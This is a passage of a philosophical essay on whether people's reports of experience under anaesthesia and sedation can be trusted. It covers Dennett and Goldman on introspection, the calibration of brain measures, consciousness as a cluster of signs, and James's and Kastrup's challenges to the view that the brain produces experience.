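Michel quotes a 2002 passage in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers brain activity that correlates with what people say about their experience. This activity confirms their reports only if it is itself an accurate sign of consciousness, and Goldman asks how anyone could establish that without relying on reports.

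Errors in the reports can lead researchers to choose the wrong brain measure. Suppose researchers wake 100 sedated volunteers, 60 of whom were having an experience. Twelve of the 60 forget it at once, and nobody invents one, so the researchers collect 48 reports of an experience and 52 of none. A perfect measure of experience would match only 88 of the 100 reports, while a measure of whether the brain had formed a memory would match them all. Researchers who took every report at face value would choose the memory measure, and would then tell patients who had forgotten an experience that they never had one.

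### Dennett and Goldman on taking people's word

Daniel Dennett proposed that researchers treat reports as data to explain, without first deciding whether they are true. He called this method *heterophenomenology* and set it out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The researcher records what people say, takes it as an account of how things seem to them, and then looks for what makes things seem that way. The account may be accurate, or the person may have forgotten something or made something up.

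Dennett's method works well for a patient who says there was "nothing in between". The researcher accepts that this is how it seems to the patient now and looks for the cause, for example by checking which drugs the patient had and whether the patient responded to commands with a free hand. A recorded report is observable behaviour like any other, so researchers who distrust introspection have no reason to exclude it from the third-party evidence.

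Goldman thought that scientists do not and should not stay so neutral. To conclude from blindsight that vision can be unconscious, they have to believe patients who say that they see nothing. Similarly, Valli's interviews can show how often the men had experiences while sedated, but only if most of the men were telling the truth. Goldman accepted that nobody can independently check whether introspection is generally reliable. But we also can't check whether memory or perception is generally reliable without using it, and we reasonably rely on both unless we have a particular reason for doubt.

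Anaesthesia gives particular reasons for doubt, but mostly about memory. Goldman's defence applies well to a patient's two squeezes signalling pain, because that answer hardly depends on memory. It gives much less support to the same patient's statement the next day that there was no pain.

The two philosophers differ less in practice than in principle. Once a researcher using Dennett's method has ruled out invention and confusion, the simplest explanation of a vivid dream report is usually that the person dreamed. *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a similar practice in the field, where researchers give priority to introspective reports but also use other behaviour and bodily responses.

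### How thermometers came to correct the hand

Michel answers the primacy worry with an example from the history of thermometers. The first thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature without a numbered scale, had to agree with people's sensations of hot and cold, because their makers had nothing else to check them against. The makers knew that these sensations were often inaccurate, but they had no reason to doubt them in most ordinary cases, and in those cases the thermoscopes agreed with them.

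They also knew of cases in which the hand must be wrong. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, and it can't be both. A thermoscope did not have this problem. It was as good as the hand in the easy cases and better in the hard ones, so people could reasonably use it to correct the sensations that had first justified it.

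McKilliam thinks this example does not quite answer the worry. In the lukewarm water, one sensation contradicts another, so you know something is wrong before you look at the thermometer, whereas a patient who reports a blank does not contradict themselves. McKilliam therefore imagines that you put a hand in one bucket, then in a second, and the second feels warmer, but the thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations are consistent, because the buckets could really differ in temperature. But thermometers have agreed with people's sensations in a great many other cases, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if their readings had nothing to do with what people feel. If you can find no fault in this particular reading, the best explanation is that your sensation was wrong.

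By the same reasoning, researchers can use a brain measure developed from reports to correct some of those reports, as long as the measure agrees with most of them and, where they disagree, a mistake in the report is the best explanation.

The makers of thermometers, however, had the advantage of clear cases at both ends, since everyone agrees that boiling water is hot and ice is cold. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, point out that we can be confident that a normal waking person is conscious, but not equally confident that a sleeping or anaesthetised person is unconscious. They accept brain death with a flat EEG as a clear case of unconsciousness. But a brain-dead patient differs from a sedated one in so many ways that a measure could separate brain death from wakefulness perfectly and still be useless for sedation. The lack of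 a clear case closer to sedation is a serious obstacle to calibrating any measure of unconsciousness. McKilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, also warns that refining measures step by step faces serious challenges in consciousness science.

### Consciousness as a cluster of signs

Shea and Bayne (2010), in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, propose a more general way to move beyond reports. They compare consciousness with hepatitis C. Before anyone had identified the virus, doctors could diagnose the disease, with some mistakes, from signs of liver inflammation and the patient's history, and by excluding other causes. Because the signs tended to occur together, researchers looked for something that produced them all, and found the virus. Doctors can now test for it directly, including in people without the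 usual signs.

Philosophers call a category like this a *natural kind*, because its members share an underlying nature. Dirt is different: nothing could have every appearance of dirt and fail to be dirt. If consciousness is a natural kind, its signs should form what Shea and Bayne call a *nomological cluster*. A set of signs is such a cluster if

1. they occur together more often than chance would produce, given what else we know, and
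2. observing some of them is a reason to expect the others.

The ability to report would be one sign in the cluster, alongside patterns of brain activity and certain kinds of learning. If a single underlying property best explains why the signs go together, then each sign is direct evidence of that property. Shea and Bayne use this to answer the objection that every brain measure is only indirect evidence of an ability to report. Researchers started with reports because they were available, just as doctors started with inflamed livers, but researchers don't have to keep treating reports as decisive.

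One of their candidates is a kind of learning that requires no speech. A researcher repeatedly plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at the person's eye, until the person blinks at the tone alone. If the puff arrives while the tone is still sounding, people can learn the link without being aware of it. If a short silence separates them, healthy people seem to learn it only when they have noticed that the tone predicts the puff. An unresponsive patient who learned the second version might therefore have been aware of the tone and the puff. But this sign is disputed. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel recommends a forthcoming paper by Michel to anyone tempted to infer consciousness in animals from such learning, and finds its challenge to the background assumptions convincing.

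Research on mental images shows how a cluster can test reports that nobody else can check. Some people say they never see anything in their mind's eye, a condition called aphantasia. McKilliam describes three physical differences between them and other people:

- **Competing images.** When each eye sees a different coloured grid, people see one grid for a while and then the other. Imagining the green grid beforehand makes it more likely to appear first, but this hardly happens in people with aphantasia.
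- **Fear.** Frightening stories raise the electrical conductance of their skin less than other people's, although frightening pictures affect them normally.
- **Pupils.** Other people's pupils respond to the brightness of an imagined object. Theirs do not, although they respond normally to real light.

The reports therefore seem to reflect a real difference between people. If someone claimed to have vivid mental images but showed none of these effects in sound experiments, we would have good reason to think they were mistaken. But in a task that involves mentally rotating shapes, people with low imagery scores showed the same pattern of response times as everyone else.

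The reverse case is harder, because someone who denied having mental images but showed all three effects might be wrong or might have images unconsciously. McKilliam suggests looking for independent evidence that people with only unconscious images exist as a separate group. The epilepsy patients whose neurons tracked a podcast raise the same difficulty.

A cluster could also help identify the 12 volunteers in the imagined study who had experiences but forgot them. Suppose their brain activity resembled that of the 48 who reported an experience, and fewer people with such activity reported no experience when researchers asked sooner or used a drug that spared memory. Forgetting would then be the best explanation, and researchers could reclassify the 12 despite what they said. This correction would still rely on other reports, since it requires most of the 48 positive reports to be true.

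Some philosophers doubt that consciousness is a natural kind and suspect that the word covers several loosely related things. Shea and Bayne reply that this is an empirical question and that the signs of consciousness need not agree perfectly. Anaesthesia is a hard test for their proposal because drugs can remove some signs and leave others. Patients obey commands they will never remember, and volunteers given ketamine dream without responding. If each sign turned out to have a separate cause, there would be no single property for a test to detect.

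### Checking tests against one another

Bayne later developed the proposal with a larger group in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024), which describes three ways to show that a test for consciousness works. One is to argue that it is a version of a test people already accept, as when researchers treat covert command-following like visible command-following, but this cannot show that the accepted test was right. Another is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness, but at least 22 theories have serious supporters, and researchers would need tests to decide which theory is true.

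The group prefers a third approach, which it calls the iterative natural kind strategy. Researchers begin by trying many imperfect tests on healthy adults who can report their experiences. They keep the tests whose results agree, apply them to people in similar conditions, such as sleep and sedation, and only later move on to very different beings. Results from each new group can change how much researchers trust a test in earlier groups. In the Oslo experiment, for example, volunteers' dream reports gave researchers a reason to distrust low complexity scores.

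When two tests disagree, Bayne and colleagues recommend asking which is more likely to have failed, given what is known about each. The same question applies when a report conflicts with a brain measure.

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch accept the strategy but want researchers to include many animal species from the start. They also ask whether PCI tracks experience itself or only states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which might occur with or without experience. The Oslo results fit their suspicion. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they are not sure how far the two groups disagree. Animals could add signs to the cluster, but they can't report whether they were dreaming, so they are of little help in interpreting a blank.

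In *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports*, Elizabeth Irvine argues that researchers trust reports when they match other evidence and ignore them when they don't, so reports do little to justify any conclusion. Michel answers that each kind of evidence can expose errors in the other. Research on anaesthesia supports him. When patients squeezed a hand under anaesthesia, researchers had reason to discount their later reports of remembering nothing. Dream reports also gave researchers reason to doubt that either unresponsiveness or low-complexity brain activity shows that someone is unconscious.

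### Which reports deserve the most trust

Reports are weaker than third-party evidence in some cases and stronger in others, depending mainly on how soon the person speaks and whether they report an experience or say they had none. The table ranks reports, roughly from strongest to weakest, as evidence about whether an experience occurred during the period in question.

| Type of report | Example | Most likely error |
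|---|---|---|
| Positive, at the time | Two squeezes to signal pain | A misunderstood instruction |
| Positive, prompt and detailed | A dream described on waking | Invention, or a dream that occurred during waking |
| Positive and late, with details others can check | A remark about an unconnected catheter | Someone mentioned it afterwards |
| Positive and late, with nothing to check | A tunnel of light, described weeks later | The wrong time, or later embellishment |
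| White report | "I dreamed, but I don't know what" | A feeling of having dreamed without a dream |
| Negative and prompt | "Nothing", on waking | Forgetting, or a strict standard |
| Negative and late | "I recall nothing", the next day | Forgetting |

This ranking is approximate. A white report given on waking could well be better evidence than a story a patient has retold for years.

Negative reports rank last partly because nobody can make one at the time. People can truthfully say "I am not in pain" or "I can't see a light", but nobody can truthfully say "I am having no experience", since being aware of saying it is an experience. Nilsen and colleagues point out that one cannot experience non-experience. Someone who says they were unconscious is therefore always inferring it afterwards, usually from a lack of memories.

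"I experienced nothing" is also a very broad conclusion. It is true only if the patient had no dream, sound, pain or stray image at any point in a three-hour operation, whereas a ten-second dream is enough to make "I had a dream" true. The next day, a patient has little evidence for so broad a claim. "I recall nothing" is more careful and probably true, but it is a claim about memory.

Negative reports also depend heavily on how researchers ask. After the 52 attempts to wake volunteers in Oslo, only one answer to "What did you experience?" was a clear statement that there had been nothing. When the researchers then asked "Did you experience anything?", eight answers were "no". Bajwa and colleagues combined the answers to both questions and classed only five awakenings as reports of no experience, so at least three of the eight "no" answers came from awakenings they did not class that way.

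A positive report can be wrong about the content of an experience but right that there was one. The volunteer who described being part of a wolf pack may have made up some details while talking, but could still have been dreaming. The claim that a person experienced something is always at least as probable as any particular account of what it was. Most of Schwitzgebel's examples concern content, so they give less reason to distrust reports when deciding whether a patient was conscious.

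A prompt and detailed report can outweigh a brain measure. Suppose a sedated volunteer has a 30% chance of having had an experience, then wakes and immediately tells a vivid story. If such stories are ten times as common after an experience as after none, the chance rises to 81%. Now suppose the EEG just before waking had low complexity, and that low readings are three times as common without experience as with it. If the errors in the two kinds of evidence are unrelated, the chance falls only to 59%. But if the volunteer was given a drug that almost abolishes memory and recalls nothing the next day, the lack of recall lowers the chance only from 30% to 29%. The same EEG reading then lowers it to 12%, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from the EEG.

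These figures are guesses, but the Oslo study suggests three may be too favourable to the brain measure at that depth of sedation. Ten is harder to judge. Choice blindness shows that people can give detailed and confident explanations of things that never happened. However, those participants were holding a photograph they believed they had chosen, and a researcher asked them to explain why. The Oslo volunteers were asked an open question and knew that "nothing" was an acceptable answer. Bajwa and colleagues think a report with scenes and a story justifies high confidence that there was an experience, and warn against dismissing reports simply because the person was sedated.

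Stronger brain evidence could reverse the result. If a cardiac arrest survivor describes a vivid experience and a reliable recording shows a flat EEG for two minutes, the recording is a good reason to doubt that the experience happened then, though it could have happened at another time.

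## What the loss of experience shows about the brain's part in it

People given enough propofol stop reporting any experience, and they start talking again soon after the drug is stopped. Many people conclude from this that experience depends on brain activity. The evidence is unusually direct, but the conclusion assumes that the drug removes experience itself, and not only the ability to show or remember it.

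People also draw conclusions of very different strength from the same observation:

- *Reportable dependence*: the experiences that people can tell others about depend on brain activity.
- *Full dependence*: every experience does, including those that nobody can report.
- *Identity*: an experience is nothing over and above brain activity.

According to Nilsen and colleagues, consciousness science rests on the assumption that a person's mental state cannot change without a change in the brain. Most researchers therefore start from the view that the mind depends fully, or almost fully, on the brain, and do not try to test it.

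### What a drug adds to a correlation

Brain activity and experience change together as people fall asleep, but that correlation alone doesn't show which depends on which, or whether something else changes both. An anaesthetist, by contrast, chooses when to give a drug and how much. If researchers randomly assign volunteers to a drug or a placebo, their condition beforehand is unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups.

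This is the idea behind the *interventionist* account of causation, which *Not in the drug, not in the brain* applies to psychedelics. On this account, if X causes Y, changing X is a way of changing Y. By this test, there is good evidence that anaesthetics cause the loss of reports, since researchers can raise or lower the dose and repeat the experiment in the same person. They can also narrow down where the drug acts. Curare paralyses the muscles but leaves experience intact, so paralysis does not explain the loss of experience. In Pal's rats, carbachol reversed the effect of sevoflurane when delivered to the prefrontal cortex but not to the parietal cortex.

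*A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher John Searle, who proposed that researchers test whether they can switch consciousness off by stopping the relevant brain activity and on by starting it. The rats that woke while still breathing the anaesthetic are about as close as anyone has come to switching consciousness on.

But these experiments measure reports and behaviour. A drug that makes reports rarer may have lowered *p* (the chance of an experience), *r* (the chance of recalling it) or both. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* illustrates the problem with a rat in a maze. Damage to the rat's motor cortex will spoil its performance because the rat needs the motor cortex to run. This doesn't show that the motor cortex stores the rat's memory of the maze. Similarly, a drug may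 prevent a person from reporting an experience without preventing the experience itself.

This objection does not refute reportable dependence, which is a claim about experiences that people can report. The best evidence for it may come from drugs that alter experiences people can describe, rather than from the blank. Ketamine gives people vivid dreams, and painkillers make pain fade while the patient is awake to describe the change. The inference from these cases does not rely on an absence of memories.

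The claim that all experience depends fully on the brain goes further than any of these experiments can show. A patient who dreamed undetected through an operation would not be a counterexample, because the patient's brain was active throughout. A counterexample would be an experience that occurred while the brain was doing nothing relevant. Some reports from cardiac arrest are claimed to be examples, but none establishes that the experience happened during that time. Drugs and injuries change every kind of experience that researchers have been able to check, so by extrapolation the kinds that people cannot report probably depend on the brain too. That inference seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly.

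### From dependence to identity

Defenders of materialism often say that the brain causes the mind. *What Is Consciousness?* (2012), a sceptical blogger's reply to one of materialism's critics, notes that some readers objected to this wording because it seems to make the mind a separate thing. The objection is reasonable, because a cause and its effect are normally two things, whereas if the mind and the brain's activity are identical, there is only one. The blogger's definition, that the mind is what the brain does, is closer to identity, but the loss of experience under propofol cannot show that it is true, because experience would also disappear if brain activity produced it as a separate effect.

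Explaining anaesthesia would not solve what philosophers call the *hard problem*, the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. Suppose that anaesthetics work by disrupting the brain's constant prediction of its own input. *What Would a Proper Explanation of Anesthesia Look Like?* points out that anyone who then equates such prediction with consciousness must attribute consciousness to anything that makes such predictions, even a computer, and must still explain how a physical process produces a feeling.

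Klein and Barron (2020), in *How experimental neuroscientists can fix the hard problem of consciousness*, are more hopeful. They argue that the problem for a materialist is to explain why brain and experience are related in this way and not another. They propose looking for *second-order interventions*, which change how one thing depends on another. For example, heating water makes it boil, but lowering the air pressure changes the temperature at which it boils. Someone who knows both facts understands boiling better than someone who knows only the first. They also want *invariant generalisations*, which still hold when conditions change. "This dose of propofol stops people responding" is a poor one, because it applies to a single drug. A rule that held for every anaesthetic, for sleep and for brain injury would explain much more.

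In Pal's rats, carbachol changed the effect of a constant dose of sevoflurane, which makes it something like a second-order intervention. But it changed the link between a drug and waking, and to make progress on the hard problem, researchers would have to change the link between brain activity and experience. They might do this by finding conditions in which the same activity in one area goes with a different feeling.

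Klein and Barron also expect safe and reliable self-intervention to be important. Anaesthetics allow this only while some experience remains. A researcher can take a small dose and notice a sound becoming faint, but nobody can notice that their experience has stopped.

In a companion paper, *First-Person Interventions and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Barron and Klein suggest that the hard problem seems hard because experience seems arbitrary, as if the same brain activity could have felt different or like nothing. They think that the interventions that solve the problem should also remove this impression. This is plausible, since many once-baffling connections stopped seeming arbitrary when scientists learned to manipulate them. But it is a materialist hope, and someone who doubts that experience is identical to brain activity could accept every result and say that the experiments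 had only described the connection in more detail.

*Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* takes that position, arguing that no amount of physical detail can account for experience, just as no amount of travel within two dimensions can reach a third. This comparison assumes that experience is a separate dimension, which a materialist denies.

### James: the brain as coloured glass

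William James, in *Human Immortality* (1898), accepted for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain, but he distinguished three kinds of function. A kettle *produces* steam. A crossbow's trigger *releases* the string but does not supply its force. A coloured glass *transmits* light from another source and changes it on the way. Physiologists took it for granted that the brain produces consciousness. James thought it might instead transmit a consciousness that already exists, and limit it to the form of one person's mind.

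On this view, a fully active brain lets a great deal of consciousness through, and a sleeping brain lets through only an occasional wave. An anaesthetic would also reduce how much gets through. When the brain stops, that person's stream of consciousness disappears from the natural world, but its source is unharmed. James's notes quote the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who argued similarly that a man who passes out from a head injury may have lost only the mechanism through which his consciousness showed itself.

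James denied that production was the simpler theory. He said that scientists observe only that brain activity and consciousness vary together, and that nobody could explain how a brain would produce a feeling any better than how it would transmit one. Under the transmission theory, consciousness at least doesn't have to arise afresh in every brain. The theory could also accommodate apparitions and mediums who seemed to know things they had never been told, and James believed some of these reports.

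The transmission theory fits the evidence from anaesthesia as well as the production theory does. Both lead us to expect that reports will fade as the dose rises and return as it falls, and that different drugs will have different effects. The loss of experience is about equally probable on either theory, so it cannot favour one over the other. James was right about this, and it means that anaesthesia does not prove that mind and brain are identical.

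Another weakness of the theory is that it can accommodate almost any effect of a drug on the brain. James supposed that brain activity lowers a barrier, so suppressing that activity would reduce consciousness. Schiller described the body as a mechanism for holding consciousness back, so suppressing that mechanism might be expected to set consciousness free. If anaesthetised patients regularly woke reporting extraordinary insight, a transmission theorist could have explained that too. Because the theory could have explained either result, the observed loss of experience gives it little support.

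We also know that coloured glass transmits light because we can measure the light before it reaches the glass, but nobody has detected consciousness before it reaches a brain. Both theories require a brain and an unknown link between it and experience, but the transmission theory also requires a source of consciousness outside the brain.

A further difficulty is how much the brain contributes to experience. Drugs and injuries affect people's memory, reasoning and character, as well as how much they experience. The more of this the brain supplies, the less the source has to provide. In a later preface, James reported that many critics had complained that, as a consequence, the larger consciousness would outlive the brain but the person would not. In his notes to the lecture, he left open whether the source is one mind or many.

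The production and transmission theories differ over whether people could know things that never reached them through the senses. James expected some cases of this, but the usual production theory does not allow for them. No sufficiently rigorous study of cardiac arrest has confirmed such a case. Production is the better working assumption, mainly because transmission adds a source of consciousness outside the brain that has yet to explain anything new.

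### Kastrup: memory goes, experience stays

James could agree that an anaesthetised patient has no experience in the ordinary sense, but the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup doubts it. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (2017), he defends the view that everything exists within one universal consciousness. On this view, each person's mind is a partly closed-off portion of that consciousness, and the living body, including the brain, is what that portion looks like from outside. A drug that disturbs the brain is then one set of experiences disturbing another, much as a thought can disturb an emotion. An anaesthetised patient with no inner life would be a serious problem for this view, because it takes a living body to be the outward appearance of an inner life.

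Kastrup answers that people who wake from an anaesthetic can be sure only that they remember nothing. Someone may get up believing they experienced nothing overnight, then suddenly recall an intense dream that afternoon. He also cites experiences in people who seemed unconscious: visions during fainting, memorable dreams during blackouts caused by high acceleration, and sleep experiences other than dreams, such as bodily sensations.

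A second paper from the same year, *There Is an 'Unconscious,' but It May Well Be Conscious* (Kastrup, 2017), adds that people can report an experience only if they know they are having it. Kastrup asks readers to notice the air moving through their nostrils. They were presumably feeling it a moment earlier without knowing that they felt it. He suggests that much of the brain activity researchers associate with consciousness may correspond only to this reflection on experience. An anaesthetic might therefore remove reflection and memory but leave experience untouched.

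In the formula, Kastrup suggests that *p* stays at 1 and only *r* falls. Much of the evidence fits this. Patients squeeze a hand on command and remember nothing, and sedated volunteers who are questioned at once usually describe some experience. He is also right that reports cannot distinguish a process that nobody experiences from an experience that nobody can report.

It is harder to believe that *p*, the chance of having an experience, never falls. None of the 12 volunteers given propofol or xenon in Sarasso's experiment recalled an experience. If all 12 had one, then *r*, the chance of recalling it, was probably below about 22%. With a higher *r*, at least one volunteer would have recalled something in at least 95 of 100 such experiments. The volunteers given ketamine did recall their dreams, so Kastrup has to assume that propofol and xenon destroy memories that ketamine spares. That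 could be true, particularly of propofol, but his theory gives no independent reason to assume it.

A lack of self-reflection cannot be much of the explanation for a complete blank either. As Kastrup himself says, people seldom reflect on their experience while dreaming, yet they can describe their dreams after waking. If an experience leaves a memory, the person can reflect on it later, so the main explanation for a complete blank has to be forgetting.

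His examples are weaker than they look. One of his sources for visions during loss of consciousness is a personal account on Erowid, a website about drugs. People who black out under high acceleration may dream as they come round, rather than while they are unconscious. He also cites "implicit perception" during anaesthesia, which need not involve experience. Even if all the examples were sound, they would show only that some apparently unconscious people have experiences, not that all of them do.

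Kastrup's own theory may count against him. If brain activity is what a person's experience looks like from outside, then greatly reduced brain activity should be what greatly reduced experience looks like. Under deep anaesthesia the EEG can go flat. He could reply that whatever experience remains appears as the rest of the living body, or as activity too deep for the electrodes to detect. But it would be odd if a rich inner life looked almost the same from outside as no experience at all.

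His view can also be tested by asking people sooner. If some blanks are real, some people should still report "nothing" however quickly researchers ask and however little the drug affects memory. So far, even some of Valli's undrugged sleepers have reported nothing, though they may have forgotten their dreams, since people forget ordinary dreams quickly.

### Comparing conscious with unconscious states

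Most researchers leave these disputes aside and ask which brain activity consciousness requires. They usually use the *contrast method*, comparing a conscious state with an unconscious one and looking for activity present only in the conscious state.

Gennaro argues that the primary visual and auditory areas are not enough for conscious sight and hearing, because they stay active under propofol. Mehta and Mashour had used similar evidence in 2013 to support *first-order* theories, on which a perception is conscious if it represents the world and is available to guide action and belief. Gennaro thinks the evidence supports his higher-order theory instead, on which consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states. Anaesthetics mainly disrupt areas between the early sensory cortex and the prefrontal cortex, and he thinks these thoughts occur in those areas. Mehta and Mashour had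 assumed that a higher-order theorist would place many of them in the prefrontal cortex. Comparing the brain with and without anaesthesia shows roughly where activity changes, but the two sides disagree about what that activity does.

The loss of experience also cannot show that any brain activity is sufficient for experience by itself. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, take the example of a brain area that becomes active when people see faces but not when they see houses. Nobody expects a slice of that area in a dish to see a face when it is electrically stimulated. The experiment shows only that the activity makes a difference to what people see when they are awake and the rest of their brain is working, much as striking a match starts a fire when there is oxygen in the room. They recommend looking for such *difference-makers* instead of a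 minimal set of neurons that guarantees an experience. *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* similarly separates what makes up an experience from what merely accompanies it.

Klein and his co-authors also question the assumption that an experience has the same basis in every state. Perhaps seeing a face while awake requires activity that dreaming of one does not. If so, comparing waking and anaesthetised people would show what waking experience requires, and researchers might mistake this for what all experience requires.

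### If nobody can be sure the patient is unconscious

Nilsen's team raises a more basic objection, which is that researchers generally assume that one side of the contrast is unconscious. The team found 292 papers from one decade with both "unconsciousness" and "anesthesia" in the title or abstract. The assumption can make a theory look better than it is. For example, researchers compare wakefulness with anaesthesia and find slow waves under the drug. They then treat slow waves as a feature of unconsciousness and credit a theory for explaining them, without having checked that the patients were unconscious. Gennaro's argument has the same gap, because if some patients heard sounds and forgot them, the auditory cortex might have been enough after all.

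Nilsen and colleagues propose three remedies. The *pragmatic* one is to measure how closely a state resembles normal wakefulness. A close resemblance is a reason to think the person is conscious, but a weak one leaves the question open. This sensible approach would have prevented some overconfident claims about low complexity, but researchers can't use it to draw conclusions about the states that differ most from wakefulness. The team also warns that abandoning the word "unconscious" could weaken support for the tools doctors use to assess patients with brain injuries.

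The *descriptive* remedy replaces a single label with a profile. Moderate propofol anaesthesia, for instance, might be described as a state in which some people obey commands, some later describe dreams, and new memories fade quickly. Researchers can then see which brain measure goes with which ability across many drugs and conditions. This is probably the most useful proposal for anaesthetists, who need to know whether a patient can feel the surgery more than whether the patient is conscious in general. Researchers still can't tell from the profile whether a patient who shows none of these signs is having an experience.

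The *predictive* remedy is to work out from brain activity what a person is experiencing. Researchers would develop the method on awake people, whose reports they trust, and gradually extend it to states in which reports are doubtful. Nilsen's team admits that nobody can fully validate the method where there are no reports, and that a brain may contain readable information that the person does not experience. The second problem is serious, since hippocampal neurons tracked a podcast under propofol.

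Researchers can also compare people who report an experience with people who report none, all in the same drug state. This removes most of the drug's own effect from the comparison, but such studies have so far given mixed results. Some of the people who report nothing will also have had an experience and forgotten it, so their reports don't reliably show that experience was absent.

### What a doubtful baseline still allows

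How much harm those forgotten experiences do is possible to calculate. Let *A* be the average of some brain measure in people who are having an experience and *B* the average in people who are not. Let *e* be the share of the "no experience" group who in fact had one and forgot it. If forgotten experiences look the same in the brain as remembered ones, that group's average is eA + (1 − e)B. The difference that researchers observe between the groups is therefore

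A − [eA + (1 − e)B] = (1 − e)(A − B)

Forgotten experiences make the measured difference smaller than the true difference, A − B, but they do not reverse it or create a difference where there is none. Suppose 70% of sedated volunteers have an experience. If they recall nine in ten of these experiences, *e* is 0.19 and researchers measure 81% of the true difference. If they recall only half, *e* is 0.54 and researchers measure 46%.

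A smaller difference takes more people to detect, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − e)². Compared with a perfect baseline, researchers would need about one and a half times as many volunteers in the first case and nearly five times as many in the second. For this reason alone, studies with few negative reports, like the one in Oslo, could easily miss a real difference.

If forgotten experiences differ in the brain from remembered ones, the contrast may pick out memory instead of experience, which is part of the calibration problem. Studying more volunteers will not fix this. It also will not fix a comparison between wakefulness and anaesthesia, because the two differ in much besides experience.

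A doubtful baseline also weakens some conclusions much more than others. To show that a kind of brain activity is *not sufficient* for experience, researchers need a case of the activity without the experience, so they have to be confident that the person was experiencing nothing. Gennaro makes this kind of claim about activity in the sensory areas. If activity in the auditory cortex were enough for hearing, every anaesthetised patient who showed it would have heard something and forgotten it. That is hard to believe of all of them, which supports his claim, but the support is only as good as our estimate of how common forgotten hearing is.

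To show that a kind of activity is *not necessary* for experience, researchers need the opposite case, an experience without the activity. They can then rely on evidence that an experience occurred, which is usually stronger than evidence that none did. Pal's walking rats are used in this way to argue that normal coherence isn't necessary, and the Oslo dreamers to argue that a waking level of complexity isn't. The Oslo argument depends on when the dreams occurred, but both arguments would hold even if every supposedly unconscious subject in the comparison had been dreaming.
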